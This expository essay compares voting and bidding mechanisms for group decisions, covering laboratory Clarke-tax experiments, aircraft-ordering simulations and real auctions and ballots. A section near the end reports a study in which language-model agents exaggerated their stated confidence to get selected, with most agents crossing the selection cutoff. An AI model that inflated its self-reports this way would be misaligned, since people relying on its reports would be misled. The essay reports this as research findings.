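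*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Wakayama and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2006 experiment by Cason and colleagues that compared a secure mechanism with the Clarke tax for a single project. Subjects chose their best strategy significantly more often under the secure mechanism. Saijo concludes that a truthful mechanism is unlikely to be usable unless it is also secure, and notes that hardly any are. Having only a few options helps little. The outcome changes only when a different option gets the highest total, so many false reports don't affect it and cost the bidder nothing.

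### Hidden and known valuations

Attiyeh's subjects may have been confused by the rules. Homma and colleagues avoided this by giving each subject a table of earnings for every combination of two bids instead of explaining the rules. Each subject then chose a whole number from 0 to 20.

The table represented a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to agent 1 and 13 to agent 2, for a joint gain of 2. In the Clarke tax version, the two agents split the cost equally, so before any tax agent 1 lost 1 and agent 2 gained 3. If both bid honestly, the project went ahead and agent 2 paid a tax of 1 for the loss it imposed on agent 1.

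The other version used voluntary contributions. Each agent offered an amount, and if the offers covered the cost, the project went ahead and both paid what they had offered. Otherwise nobody paid. If the agents know each other's values, the theory predicts offers of 8 and 12, which give each agent a gain of 1.

In each version, some subjects saw only their own earnings and others also saw their partner's. Each of the four conditions had two sessions of 20 students, who played 20 rounds with changing partners, giving 400 decisions per condition.

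| Rule | Partner's earnings | Predicted bids, agent 1 / agent 2 | Efficient choices | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke tax | Hidden | 85% / 87% | At least 371 of 400 | $32.54 |
| Clarke tax | Known | 74% / 82% | At least 370 of 400 | $32.57 |
| Contributions | Hidden | 52% / 42% | 103 of 400 | $32.31 |
| Contributions | Known | 94% / 82% | 316 of 400 | $33.56 |

Hiding partners' earnings from each other undermined voluntary contributions but didn't change how often the Clarke tax led to the efficient choice. Subjects who didn't know what the project was worth to their partner couldn't tell how little they could offer and still get it funded. Many offered too little, and the project failed in about three quarters of the rounds. Under the Clarke tax, the best bid doesn't depend on the partner's value, so subjects didn't need to guess it.

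The Clarke tax still earned subjects very little. Over 20 rounds, a subject would have made $32 on average if no pair had built the project, and $34 if every pair had built it and wasted nothing. With earnings hidden, subjects captured about 27% of this possible gain under the Clarke tax and 16% with contributions, a difference that Homma and colleagues found insignificant in most rounds. With earnings known, they captured about 28% under the tax and 78% with contributions. The tax also left agent 1 worse off than without the project, so agent 1 would have stayed out if it could.

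Two features of the design make the Clarke tax look better. The project was worth building in every round, so subjects who bid too much for it still counted as efficient, and the experiment never tested whether a pair would turn down a bad project. The share of predicted bids is also high partly because the table counts two bids for each agent. Bids were whole numbers, so agent 1 always earned the same with 8 as with 9, and agent 2 with 12 as with 13. With earnings hidden, agent 1 bid its exact value of 9 in only 32% of rounds and agent 2 bid 13 in 42%, both below Mori and Kawagoe's 47%.

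Agent 1's most common choice was the lower bid. It cost agent 1 nothing but raised agent 2's tax from 1 to 2, which used up the whole joint gain. A subject who saw only their own earnings couldn't have known about this effect on agent 2.

Contributions may not always fail when earnings are hidden. Homma and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Marks and Croson in which groups of five built a worthwhile project in 54% of cases when values were hidden and 48% when they were known. Those groups were larger and received an explanation of the rules instead of a table. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the result.

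### Fairness and collusion

The 2022 published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports an experiment in which new subjects received an explanation of the rules instead of tables. Everyone knew both agents' values. Voluntary contributions again left people better off than the Clarke tax, which was no better at choosing the efficient option.

Some subjects in the Clarke tax sessions persistently avoided the best strategy, apparently for social reasons. Three of the 20 in the role of agent 1 kept bidding above their value, which cost them nothing and lowered their partner's tax. Three of the 20 in the role of agent 2 mostly bid too low, which stopped the project. If agent 1 bids honestly, agent 2 gains 2 from the project while agent 1 loses 1. By blocking it, agent 2 gives up 2 but closes the gap of 3 between them. Agent 2 would do this if each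 unit of unfair advantage over agent 1 bothered them more than losing two thirds of a unit of money.

A person who bids dishonestly to make earnings fairer is not making a mistake, because the proof that honest bidding is best assumes that agents care only about their own earnings. A Clarke tax that hid each agent's earnings from the other would remove the information this kind of fairness depends on.

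Subjects could also collude, as agents 2 and 3 did in the earlier example when both overstated their costs and got their way for free. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) tested this under conditions that made collusion easy. Groups chose among several alternatives, some of which set one subgroup against the other. Everybody knew everybody's preferences, and one subgroup could collude simply by having all its members make the same bid. Subgroup members rarely colluded when they couldn't talk to one another, but did so more often when they could. For a group that wants to use the Clarke tax, keeping bidders from talking in advance may therefore matter more than whether a profitable joint lie exists, and this would be hard to do with airlines that meet every day.

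### Bids that stay in the group

Under the Compensation Election, winners' payments go towards paying the losers. Oprea and colleagues had groups choose between two options. Each subject submitted one bid, which was both the amount they would pay if their chosen option won and the amount they wanted to receive if it lost. The option with the larger sum of bids won.

Bidders can manipulate these rules. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 1 bids 6 for option 2. Agent 2, who values option 1 at 2, loses whether it bids 2 or 5, but by bidding 5 it asks for 5 in compensation instead of 2. If it bids 7, it wins and owes 7 for something it values at 2. A subject who is sure that their preferred option will win can also bid for the other one, to collect compensation on top of the outcome they wanted.

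Such bidding was possible but uncommon, and bids came closer to true values in larger groups. This is surprising given the theory of multibidding, which works much like the Compensation Election when there are two options. When preferences are evenly balanced, the best bid in multibidding is a smaller share of one's preference in a large group than in a pair. If a similar calculation holds for the Compensation Election, people in larger groups moved away from their best bid and towards honesty. They may have found it natural to write down their true value when the outcome was hard to predict.

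In 2006, *Experimental Evidence on the Multibidding Mechanism*, which Pérez-Castrillo and Veszteg (2007) published as *Choosing a common project*, tested multibidding on subjects who knew only their own valuations. The largest group of subjects bid as the theory predicts, understating their preferences. The efficient option still won in roughly three quarters of cases, because understatement does little harm when everybody understates by a similar proportion.

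Three quarters is well below the near-perfect rate that Veszteg calculated for ideal bidders with evenly spread preferences. A coin toss between two options would be right half the time. But bidding errors are most likely to change the result when the options are nearly equal in total value, so the share of value lost is probably smaller than the share of wrong choices.

Good outcomes therefore don't always require honest bids. Homma's pairs made the efficient choice at least 92% of the time under the Clarke tax, even though agent 1 usually understated its value, because most false bids fell in the range that doesn't change the outcome. Homma and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Healy, in which groups of five chose the level of a public good under five different mechanisms. A close relative of the Clarke tax was the most efficient of the five, although only about half the decisions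 under it were honest. Healy's subjects behaved roughly as if they were choosing what would have paid best against the others' average choices over the last few rounds. The trading auction similarly assumes that agents respond to the current offers without planning ahead, but Healy's subjects didn't negotiate side payments.

### Small stakes, students and assigned values

In Homma's experiment, the difference between complete failure and complete success was $2, spread over 20 rounds and about two hours. A subject who worked out the best strategy could expect to gain around 10 cents a round from the project. By Smith's standard, payments this small may not outweigh boredom, curiosity or kindness. The subject who blocked the project to spare a partner gave up about 20 cents each time. An airline with thousands of euros at stake on a delayed flight would probably be less generous, but it would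 also have more reason to study the rules and look for others to collude with. Higher stakes could therefore improve or worsen the Clarke tax's results.

Homma's subjects were also students at a technical university, and they had ten minutes to study a table before they started. Homma and colleagues chose tables to make the rules as transparent as possible, but concede that tables are somewhat unrealistic outside the laboratory. Two bidders with 21 possible bids each need a table of 441 cells, and four aircraft choosing among 24 landing orders would need a table too large to read.

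Practice helps, but sometimes too slowly. When earnings were hidden, no more than 20% of Homma's subjects made the predicted contribution in the first three rounds, though the share rose in later rounds. Saijo describes tests of a mechanism by Groves and Ledyard, designed to have efficient equilibria, in which the same subjects needed several hundred repetitions before their choices settled. A town building one bridge can use a mechanism only once, and Saijo thinks a mechanism that needs even 100 repetitions has hardly any practical use.

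Experimenters also usually decide which rule a group will use, while real groups must agree on one. Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, studied how that choice depends on private information about payoffs and on the available alternatives. In the two-agent example, agent 2 bears a cost of 9 under the Clarke tax, because option 2 wins and it gets no compensation, but an average cost of 8 under a coin toss. If agent 2 knows its costs when the group picks a rule, it will vote for the coin, even though the Clarke tax chooses the efficient option. Before it learns its costs, it might well choose differently.

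Experiments with assigned values also reveal little about privacy, because subjects lose nothing if others learn the values they were given. Homma's subjects saw their partner's bid after every round and had no reason to mind. Such experiments can test whether people bid well without knowing one another's valuations, but not whether a firm would bid honestly if its bids might show a competitor what a delay costs it, or whether voters would trust an encrypted ballot.

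## Simulations with software agents

A programmer can make software agents follow a bidding rule exactly, which laboratory subjects seldom do, so simulations test the rule itself. The proofs for the trading auction don't establish how long agreement takes in practice or how often the agents choose the efficient option, so most of the evidence on both comes from simulations.

### Four aircraft and 24 landing orders

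*Noncooperative Equilibrium Selection via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper that introduced the auction, reports 1,000 simulated cases of four aircraft choosing among 24 landing orders. Each case had random arrival times, urgencies and values for a carbon emission credit, the asset that the aircraft traded. The paper compares the auction with four other ways of choosing the order: a vote with random tie-breaking, the wishes of one aircraft drawn at random, a central planner minimising total cost, and a central planner maximising fairness.

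The trading auction's excess cost over the cheapest order was 0% at both the median and the third quartile, and 20.3% in the worst case. Im and colleagues measured fairness by the Gini index, which is 0 when all four aircraft bear the same cost and 0.75 when one bears all of it. The auction's median was 0.181, so the costs of two aircraft picked at random differ by about half the average cost. This was lower than any other method's median, including that of the planner that aimed for fairness.

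Voting is a weak baseline here because, with four voters and 24 orders, ties are likely and are broken at random. Multibidding would have been a more demanding comparison, since it settles payments by the same formula as the trading auction. If every aircraft made its safe bid, the total bids would rank the orders exactly by total cost in units of the asset, and one round would be enough. However, each aircraft would have to submit its relative costs for all 24 orders, which the trading auction avoids.

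### Costs before or after payments

Im and colleagues don't say whether they count costs before or after the aircraft pay each other. In the two-agent example, the total cost is 13 before the payment and 12.6 after it, because the transferred unit is worth more to agent 2 than to agent 1. After payments, the excess cost would be about −3%, even though the agents chose the efficient option.

The median and third quartile of the excess cost are both exactly 0%. With random asset values, payments would almost always change the total slightly, so the excess cost seems to count only the landing order, before payments. If so, the auction found the cheapest order in at least three quarters of the cases.

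The Gini index seems to include the payments, because the trading auction achieved a lower index than the fairness planner. If the planner picks the order with the lowest Gini index, no method can do better just by choosing a different order. Im and colleagues attribute the result to trading, which redistributes costs. The comparison favours the auction, because a planner who could also move credits between aircraft could make their costs equal.

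Trading sometimes made costs less equal. This happened when the orders differed little in cost to begin with, so the payments were large compared with the costs they were meant to balance.

### How long agreement takes

The aircraft needed a median of 53 steps to agree, or about 13 turns each, and at most 380. The radio system in the model carries one message per second, so the median negotiation would last 53 seconds and the longest 6 minutes and 20 seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots would cover about 47 nautical miles during the longest negotiation.

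The proof's limit has more than 180 digits because it counts every combination of 75 possible values in each of the 96 cells of the profit table. Very few of these combinations occur in actual auctions. Most of the cycles involved only two of the 24 orders, although even for two orders the formula allows a cycle of about 172 million steps.

Im and colleagues also varied how quickly the trading unit shrinks. When it shrank by 1% at each cycle, the median auction took 57 steps, but the longest took 1,680. Shrinking it by more than 10% didn't make the auctions noticeably faster, which suggests that most end after only a few cycles.

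Stopping the auction early saves time but worsens the outcome. In the most extreme test, Im and colleagues stopped it at the fifth step, when each aircraft had named an order only once, and imposed the order named most often.

| | Auction runs to the end | Interrupted at the fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Median excess cost | 0% | 182.7% |
| Median Gini index | 0.181 | 0.449 |

An interrupted auction is close to a vote, and its median total cost was almost three times the minimum. The aircraft's first choices are therefore a poor guide to the efficient order, and the later pledges bring the auction closer to it.

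### What was private in the test

In this version of the model, aircraft broadcast their urgencies along with their positions and arrival times. Anyone listening could use this information to calculate what every landing order costs each aircraft, and so find the lowest-cost order without an auction. Only the value each aircraft places on a credit is private. The auction's rules would work the same way if urgencies were secret.

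Public costs also make it easier to infer an aircraft's value for a credit. In the two-agent example, a listener learns from the choices that agent 2's preference is worth between 1 and 3 units. A listener who also knows that the costs differ by 2 can infer that agent 2 values a unit at between 0.67 and 2. The true value is 1.2.

### A regulator and three control centres

The trading auction can't improve a poor list of options, so Im, Clarke and colleagues added a regulator that influences which options the agents propose. They tested the combination on a version of the collaborative trajectory options program, an American scheme for relieving congested airspace. Normally, airlines submit several possible routes for each flight and a central authority assigns one. In the simulation, the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta air traffic control centres choose the routes together, each trying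 to keep its own airspace uncongested.

The centres must agree on one bundle of routes for 30 flights that cross all three regions. Each flight has five possible routes, so there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible bundles. Each centre holds a reserve of regulatory tokens to trade with. The procedure for choosing a bundle is iterative.

1. Each centre searches for the bundle that minimises its own congestion plus a weighted sum of all three centres' congestion, and proposes it. The weights start at zero.
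2. The centres run the trading auction on the three proposals.
3. The regulator compares what each centre owes with its reserve. If every centre can pay, the winning bundle takes effect and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, the regulator divides each centre's overspending by its reserve, scales the results so that they add up to 1, adds them to the weights, and starts a new round.

Suppose Chicago has 10 tokens and owes 12, while Indianapolis has 4 and owes 8. Chicago has overspent by 20% of its reserve and Indianapolis by 100%, so their weights rise by about 0.17 and 0.83. In the next round, Atlanta also considers congestion in the other two regions, especially Indianapolis, when it proposes a bundle. As the weights grow, the three proposals become more alike, and the centres need smaller payments to agree.

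The regulator controls the process through a tax parameter, κ. No centre pays this tax to anyone. It sets what a token is worth to a centre with a reserve of R tokens:

b = 1/(κR)

For a centre with 10 tokens, a κ of 0.1 makes each token worth 1 point of congestion, so 3 tokens make up for 3 extra points. With a κ of 100, the same compensation would take 3,000 tokens. No centre in the simulation has more than 20 tokens, so with a high κ the centres keep overspending until their proposals are similar enough to need little compensation.

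### Speed against efficiency

Im, Clarke and colleagues ran the procedure 10,000 times, with random reserves of 1 to 20 tokens and values of κ from 0.1 to 100. When tokens were worth a lot, 98.44% of the runs ended in the first round, before the regulator had any influence. In the group with the least valuable tokens, the final bundle had a lower total congestion cost than the first round's winner in 90.28% of these runs, and a lower Gini index in 79.08%. A few runs ended with worse results than they started with.

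With a high κ, the auction did almost as well as a central optimiser that minimised total congestion, and in some runs it did slightly better. It could beat the optimiser only because there are too many bundles to check, so both methods rely on a search that may miss the best one.

Most of the improvement came from better proposals. A planner that picked the best of the three initial proposals got results similar to those of the trading auction with a low κ. The auction therefore chose well from the proposals it had, and only new proposals could lower congestion further. Voting did worse, and its results varied widely. Each centre's first proposal is the bundle it likes best, so three votes would normally produce a three-way tie and a random winner.

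The mathematical guarantee of efficiency is weak. If B is the most that any one centre's congestion can differ between two bundles, total congestion across three centres can differ by at most 3B. Im, Clarke and colleagues offer a rule for choosing κ without knowing the weights in advance, but it applies only to target gaps above 4B, which every bundle already meets. Their tighter limit requires nearly equal weights, which uneven reserves tend to prevent. The evidence for the procedure's efficiency therefore comes from the simulations.

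All 10,000 runs also used the same centres, flights and possible routes. They show how the procedure responds to different reserves and values of κ, but not how it would perform in a storm or heavier traffic.

The auction itself took a median of 0.03 milliseconds to compute. Almost all of the total time of about 4 seconds went into finding proposals, and in 5% of runs the total exceeded 48 seconds. These times exclude delays in sending messages between the centres.

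### What the regulator's version reveals

The centres' costs are no longer private, because each centre needs the others' congestion to calculate the weighted sum. A centre's token value can still be private, but only from the other centres. The regulator can calculate that value from κ, which it broadcasts, and the centre's reserve, which it uses to calculate overspending.

Im, Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds may leak these values through the changing weights. Sometimes one centre can calculate another's value exactly. In the example above, Chicago sees that Indianapolis's weight rose five times as much as its own. Chicago knows that it overspent by 20% of its reserve, so Indianapolis must have overspent by 100%. The auction's public tables show that Indianapolis owes 8 tokens, so its reserve must be 4, and Chicago can then use κ to calculate the token value. If only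 one centre overspends, its weight rises by 1 whatever its reserve, so the others learn only that it couldn't pay.

A higher κ therefore tends to reduce the centres' privacy and take more of their time. Im, Clarke and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with a weak intervention and strengthen it only if the results aren't good enough, but they haven't tested this.

### Agents that never bluff

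Every agent in both sets of simulations follows the rules. In the two-agent example, agent 2 got an extra unit by holding out for one more turn, but no simulated aircraft tries this. The 0% median excess cost therefore applies only to agents that always name their best option at the current offers. The simulations don't cover cases where some or all aircraft exaggerate.

The regulator's procedure may even reward exaggeration. A centre that overspends gets more weight in everyone's next proposals, and it owes nothing for the failed round because the centres settle only at the end. A centre could therefore hold out for its own bundle longer than its true preferences justify, hoping the others will propose something closer to it. It would risk a large bill if the procedure stopped earlier than it expected. Im, Clarke and colleagues leave agents that break the rules to future work.

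### Language models with something to gain

Agents built on large language models choose their own reports, so they can exaggerate without being programmed to. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of six agents in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent contributed to a task, for example with a web search, and reported how confident it was that its contribution was useful. A coordinator then used the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. This is closer to selling two identical items than to choosing a joint outcome, because each agent's reward depends only on whether the coordinator selects its own contribution.

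When selection was the only reward, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with their answers to a neutral request. Of the agents eligible under the test, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a reward for accuracy cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because it grows with the square of the error, but being selected brings the whole benefit.

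Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a calculator that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, much like the earnings tables in Homma's experiment. The agents still chose their own reports.

| Payment rule, with calculator | Average distance from the agent's own belief | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Reward for accuracy, with the benefit of selection cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% |
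| The same, plus a credit for useful contributions and the Clarke tax | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Under the first rule, the calculator mostly helped the agents see that they gained by exaggerating. Cancelling the benefit of selection was enough to make reports almost honest. Adding the Clarke tax and the credit reduced the crossings further, but the coordinator then selected the same pair as under honest reports in only 85.5% of cases, compared with 92.5% without the tax and credit.

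Both successful rules depend on checking some contributions afterwards to see whether they were useful. Nobody can check an airline's private delay cost this way, so the results give little evidence about whether language models would report such costs honestly under the Clarke tax alone.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied payments between language models. Six models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Without any added mechanism, the models consistently acted selfishly. The most effective remedies were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions, and mediators, to whom players can hand over their decisions.

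In one of the games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. Defecting then always yields 1, and cooperating always yields 2. The payment stays between the players, as in the trading auction, but the contract is easy to design because both players know all the payoffs.

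## Systems in use

Danish farmers and American television stations have bid in auctions that involved large sums and kept part of their valuations private. These auctions divided resources, whereas groups that must choose a single shared outcome have mostly used ballots, sometimes encrypted ones.

### Sugar-beet contracts in Denmark

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts that set how much each farmer had the right and the obligation to deliver. Farmers could trade these contracts but seldom did. Then the European Union cut its support for beet growing, and production rights needed to move to the farms that could still grow beet profitably. A national exchange for trading these rights opened in January 2008. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues call it the first large-scale practical use of secure computation in *Secure Multiparty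 Computation Goes Live?*.

The exchange had no obvious auctioneer. Danisco could have learned about farmers' productivity and finances from their bids and used this against them when it renegotiated their contracts. The growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction alone, because Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive. So Danisco, DKS and the research project SIMAP ran it together, each holding one random share of every bid. Any two of the three could have pooled their shares and read the bids. The parties trusted one another not to do this and, according to Bogetoft and colleagues, wanted a way to "choose not to know".

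Each farmer specified how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. As the price rises, demand falls and supply grows, so the computers could find the price where the two meet by halving the range about 12 times. The three parties then revealed that price and the amount each farmer would trade at it. The amounts entered for other prices stayed secret. The auction had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

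Of the farmers surveyed after bidding, 78% agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and 3% disagreed. The survey doesn't show that they would have bid differently without encryption, and it leaves out farmers who did not bid. Danisco and DKS were satisfied enough to run the auction again.

The technology behind the beet auction could also handle a joint outcome. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2012) mentions voting and negotiations as possible uses. If 1,229 people valued 24 options each, they would enter about 29,500 numbers, compared with the roughly 9 million that the beet auction processed. Calculating Clarke taxes would take extra comparisons, but the amount of computing alone doesn't explain why farmers got such a system and committees didn't.

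### Television channels in the United States

The incentive auction of 2016 and 2017 moved radio spectrum from television to mobile phones. The US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from stations in one auction and sold the cleared spectrum to wireless companies in another. It then fitted the remaining stations into fewer channels.

In the buying auction, the FCC offered each station a price for giving up its channel and lowered the offer round by round. A station could leave the auction at any time and stay on the air. As in the clock auctions that Milgrom and Segal studied, the winning stations never had to state the lowest price they would accept. But a station that dropped out when its offer fell below, say, $30 million revealed roughly what its channel was worth to it.

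The FCC protected losing bidders in its TV incentive auction by withholding their names for two years. TV Technology's *FCC Reveals Losing Bids, Bidders in TV Incentive Auction* reports that the agency named the winners soon after the auction closed. The data it later released showed that 858 stations had been willing to give up spectrum.

Wireless companies paid $19.8 billion for 70 MHz of spectrum, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017). Cablefax reported that stations received $10.05 billion of that, an average of about $57 million for each of the 175 winners. The broadcaster E. W. Scripps stayed out because it thought the prices were too low, according to Fortune (2017).

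Scripps could refuse to sell, but no station could refuse the new channel plan. TVNewsCheck's *FCC* counts 987 stations that had to change channels, only 30 of which had won anything in the auction. The plan was a joint outcome, because moving one station limits where its neighbours can go. The FCC didn't ask for bids on the plan. Stations could claim moving expenses from a fund that Next TV's *FCC* puts at $1.75 billion, but they couldn't name a price for consenting. If each station had held a veto, any of them could have exaggerated its losses, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem.

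### Quadratic voting in Colorado

Quadratic voting uses tokens instead of money. Each voter gets the same number of tokens and spends n² of them to cast n votes on one issue. The first vote takes 1 token, the second 3 more, the third 5 more and the fourth 7 more. Suppose that each extra vote for its preferred option is worth 6 tokens to agent 1 and 2 tokens to agent 2, in line with their preferences in the two-agent example. Agent 1 casts three votes and agent 2 casts one, in proportion to their preferences. If every vote took 1 token, both agents would cast as many as their tokens allowed. The argument assumes that all votes are equally likely to change the result.

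In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills that needed state funding. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to vote on 107 bills. The tokens were enough for 10 votes on one bill or one vote on each of 100 bills. Nobody spent all their tokens on a single bill. The year before, each lawmaker had picked 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who led the experiment, told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this had produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. A bill on the gender pay gap clearly led the new ranking.

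The votes were still an imperfect measure of what lawmakers valued. A proposal to legalise sports betting, one of the most significant of the session, got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had saved their tokens because they expected it to go ahead anyway. The ranking was also only advisory, and party leaders funded some low-ranked bills they considered too important to drop, including an overhaul of the sales tax system.

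Hansen believed that anonymity let lawmakers vote for what they truly wanted. Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) describes the procedure that the legislature later used. Lawmakers voted through personal links to a website run by the foundation RadicalxChange. The foundation held the individual scoring sheets while it added up the votes, then emailed only the totals to the legislature and destroyed the sheets. The public saw no results until 2023, when party leaders released anonymous results for 140 bills, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023).

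In January 2024, the court ruled that the secret ballots broke Colorado's open-meetings law. The judge accepted quadratic voting as lawful and useful, but held that citizens are entitled to know how their representatives set priorities. That April, lawmakers picked their top bills in an ordinary online survey, and the party published each person's choices, as KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports.

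### Encrypted ballots in online communities

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online communities whose members vote on proposals, usually with a weight proportional to how many of the community's tokens they own. Members don't spend the tokens by voting. Many DAOs vote on Snapshot, a platform with an encrypted voting option called Shielded Voting, which the developers of Shutter built.

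Many groups have used Shutter's encrypted voting tool to settle on a single outcome. *Restore Fairness to Your DAO*, Shutter's promotional page, listed more than 881 communities and 372,914 encrypted votes when copied in April 2026. An undated count on Karma, a site that hosts project pages, is lower, at 382 communities and 216,805 votes on 2,330 proposals, or about 93 votes per proposal. Both sets of figures probably come from Shutter, and some of the votes may have been preliminary polls.

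However, the encryption lasts only until voting closes, when the system reveals every ballot. It stops members from following the crowd or reacting to a running tally, but it doesn't keep their preferences private. In October 2025, Shutter's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announced a version that would keep ballots secret permanently. Shutter still listed that version as a priority in a July 2026 update.

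Permanent encryption would not be enough to keep ballots private where voters have different weights. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues give the example of a voter with a weight of 1.2 among voters who all have a weight of 1. If the total for "no" ends in .2, that voter chose "no". They tested such inferences on 3,844 past proposals from 31 DAOs, as if only the totals were public, and recovered a significant fraction of the ballots. Adding a little noise to the published totals, while still announcing the correct winner, raised the estimated cost of bribing voters by a factor of 3.5 on average. In *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure*, Li and Li (2026) propose a protocol that hides the totals from everyone, including whoever runs the count.

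Breckenridge and colleagues focus on bribery because it is already common. They report that a service called LobbyFi controls 8% to 14% of the votes on major proposals in the Arbitrum community. Money decides a joint outcome here too, but differently from the side payments in a trading auction. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 100 members $50 and earn an outsider $1,000. If each member thinks their vote has a 1% chance of changing the result, they will sell it for anything above $0.50. The outsider can buy a majority for about $26 and impose a total loss of $5,000. In the trading auction, agents who give way receive payments linked to the outcome, so they don't sell their consent for a fraction of what the outcome costs them.

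### SlotMachine's unfinished market

SlotMachine, the European project for swapping flight slots between airlines, came closest to combining confidential bids with one shared result. The airlines didn't want to pay one another money, so Schuetz and colleagues designed the market around credits, each corresponding to one minute of delay. For example, flight A holds the first slot and can wait six minutes, while flight Z holds the seventh slot and bids 60 credits for A's slot. If nobody else bids, they swap, and Z's airline gives A's airline 6 credits. Competing bids would raise that amount.

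The system for swapping air traffic flow management (ATFM) slots has to find a good list of flights within 15 minutes. Exact calculation under encryption would take too long, according to *Privacy-Preserving Implementation of an Auction Mechanism for ATFM Slot Swapping* (2023), so the project used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best lists found so far, and secure computation to score the lists. Schuetz and colleagues modelled their payments on the Clarke tax, but the algorithm can miss the best list, so their market can't rely on the proof that honest bidding is the best strategy.

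By the end of 2022, the project had built a demonstrator. According to CORDIS's *AI-powered flight allocation cuts costs and delays*, the team tested it on real and simulated data and was planning a follow-up project. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which modernises Europe's air traffic management, considers the idea feasible but describes real swaps between several airlines as the next step. In April 2026, *Regulation Zero 2* still discussed the market as a research proposal. No slot-swapping market has been widely adopted. AIT, an Austrian research institute that took part in the project, suggests that this is because practical implementations are lacking and airlines worry about business secrets.

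SlotMachine produces one list for all airlines, but it allocates separate items rather than choosing a shared outcome, because each airline cares only about the slots its own flights get. The same approach might work for the four aircraft at the waypoint. If the landing slots had fixed times, each aircraft could value four slots instead of 24 landing orders. A group that can split a joint choice into separate items may not need an auction for joint outcomes.

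### Why groups bid for things and vote on decisions

In these cases, groups use private bidding to allocate things and ballots to make joint choices. The sample is small, and firms that confidentially use auctions for joint choices would leave no public record. The pattern also has exceptions. Money enters joint choices through bargaining, as in the Wyoming power station settlement, and through vote-buying, and Colorado's ballots helped divide a budget.

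One possible reason these systems don't charge for votes is that members differ in their ability to pay, and in a joint decision a rich bidder's choice binds everyone else. Equal budgets of tokens remove this advantage, but they also give a lawmaker with a lot at stake no more influence than one with little. Schuetz and colleagues suggest giving every airline the same starting credits, perhaps 100, and leave open whether this would suit airlines of different sizes. Concern about wealth can't be the whole explanation, because DAOs give members with more tokens more influence and still don't charge for votes.

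Legitimacy explains more, at least for public bodies. The Colorado court objected to the secret ballots, not to the price of votes. Entropy Advisors' *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?* similarly favours encrypting Arbitrum votes only until voting ends, partly so that members can judge the records of the delegates who vote on their behalf. This argument for openness doesn't apply to airlines, which represent only themselves.

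Complicated mechanisms don't seem to deter bidders. The beet farmers asked few technical questions, and hundreds of stations took part in the incentive auction. It matters more whether bidders face an easy question. A station only had to decide whether to accept the current price. In Colorado, some lawmakers had to remind themselves what the square of a number was, according to Hansen. The state Senate ranked its bills instead because it was worried about software glitches. Rachel Zenzinger, who led the Senate's appropriations committee, afterwards called ranking "more straightforward".

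Collusion is a more serious problem for joint choices than for a large market, where a few farmers can hardly move a national price. Under quadratic voting, voters can gain by trading support. Suppose two lawmakers each care about only one bill, a different one for each. Alone, each can buy 10 votes for their own bill with 100 tokens. If they agree to support both bills, each can buy 7 votes for each bill with 98 tokens, giving both bills 14 votes. The reports on Colorado don't describe such deals under quadratic voting, although lawmakers had formed alliances under simpler ballots. Secret ballots make such deals hard to enforce, as do private reports under the Clarke tax, but Colorado's Democrats stopped using secret ballots in 2024.
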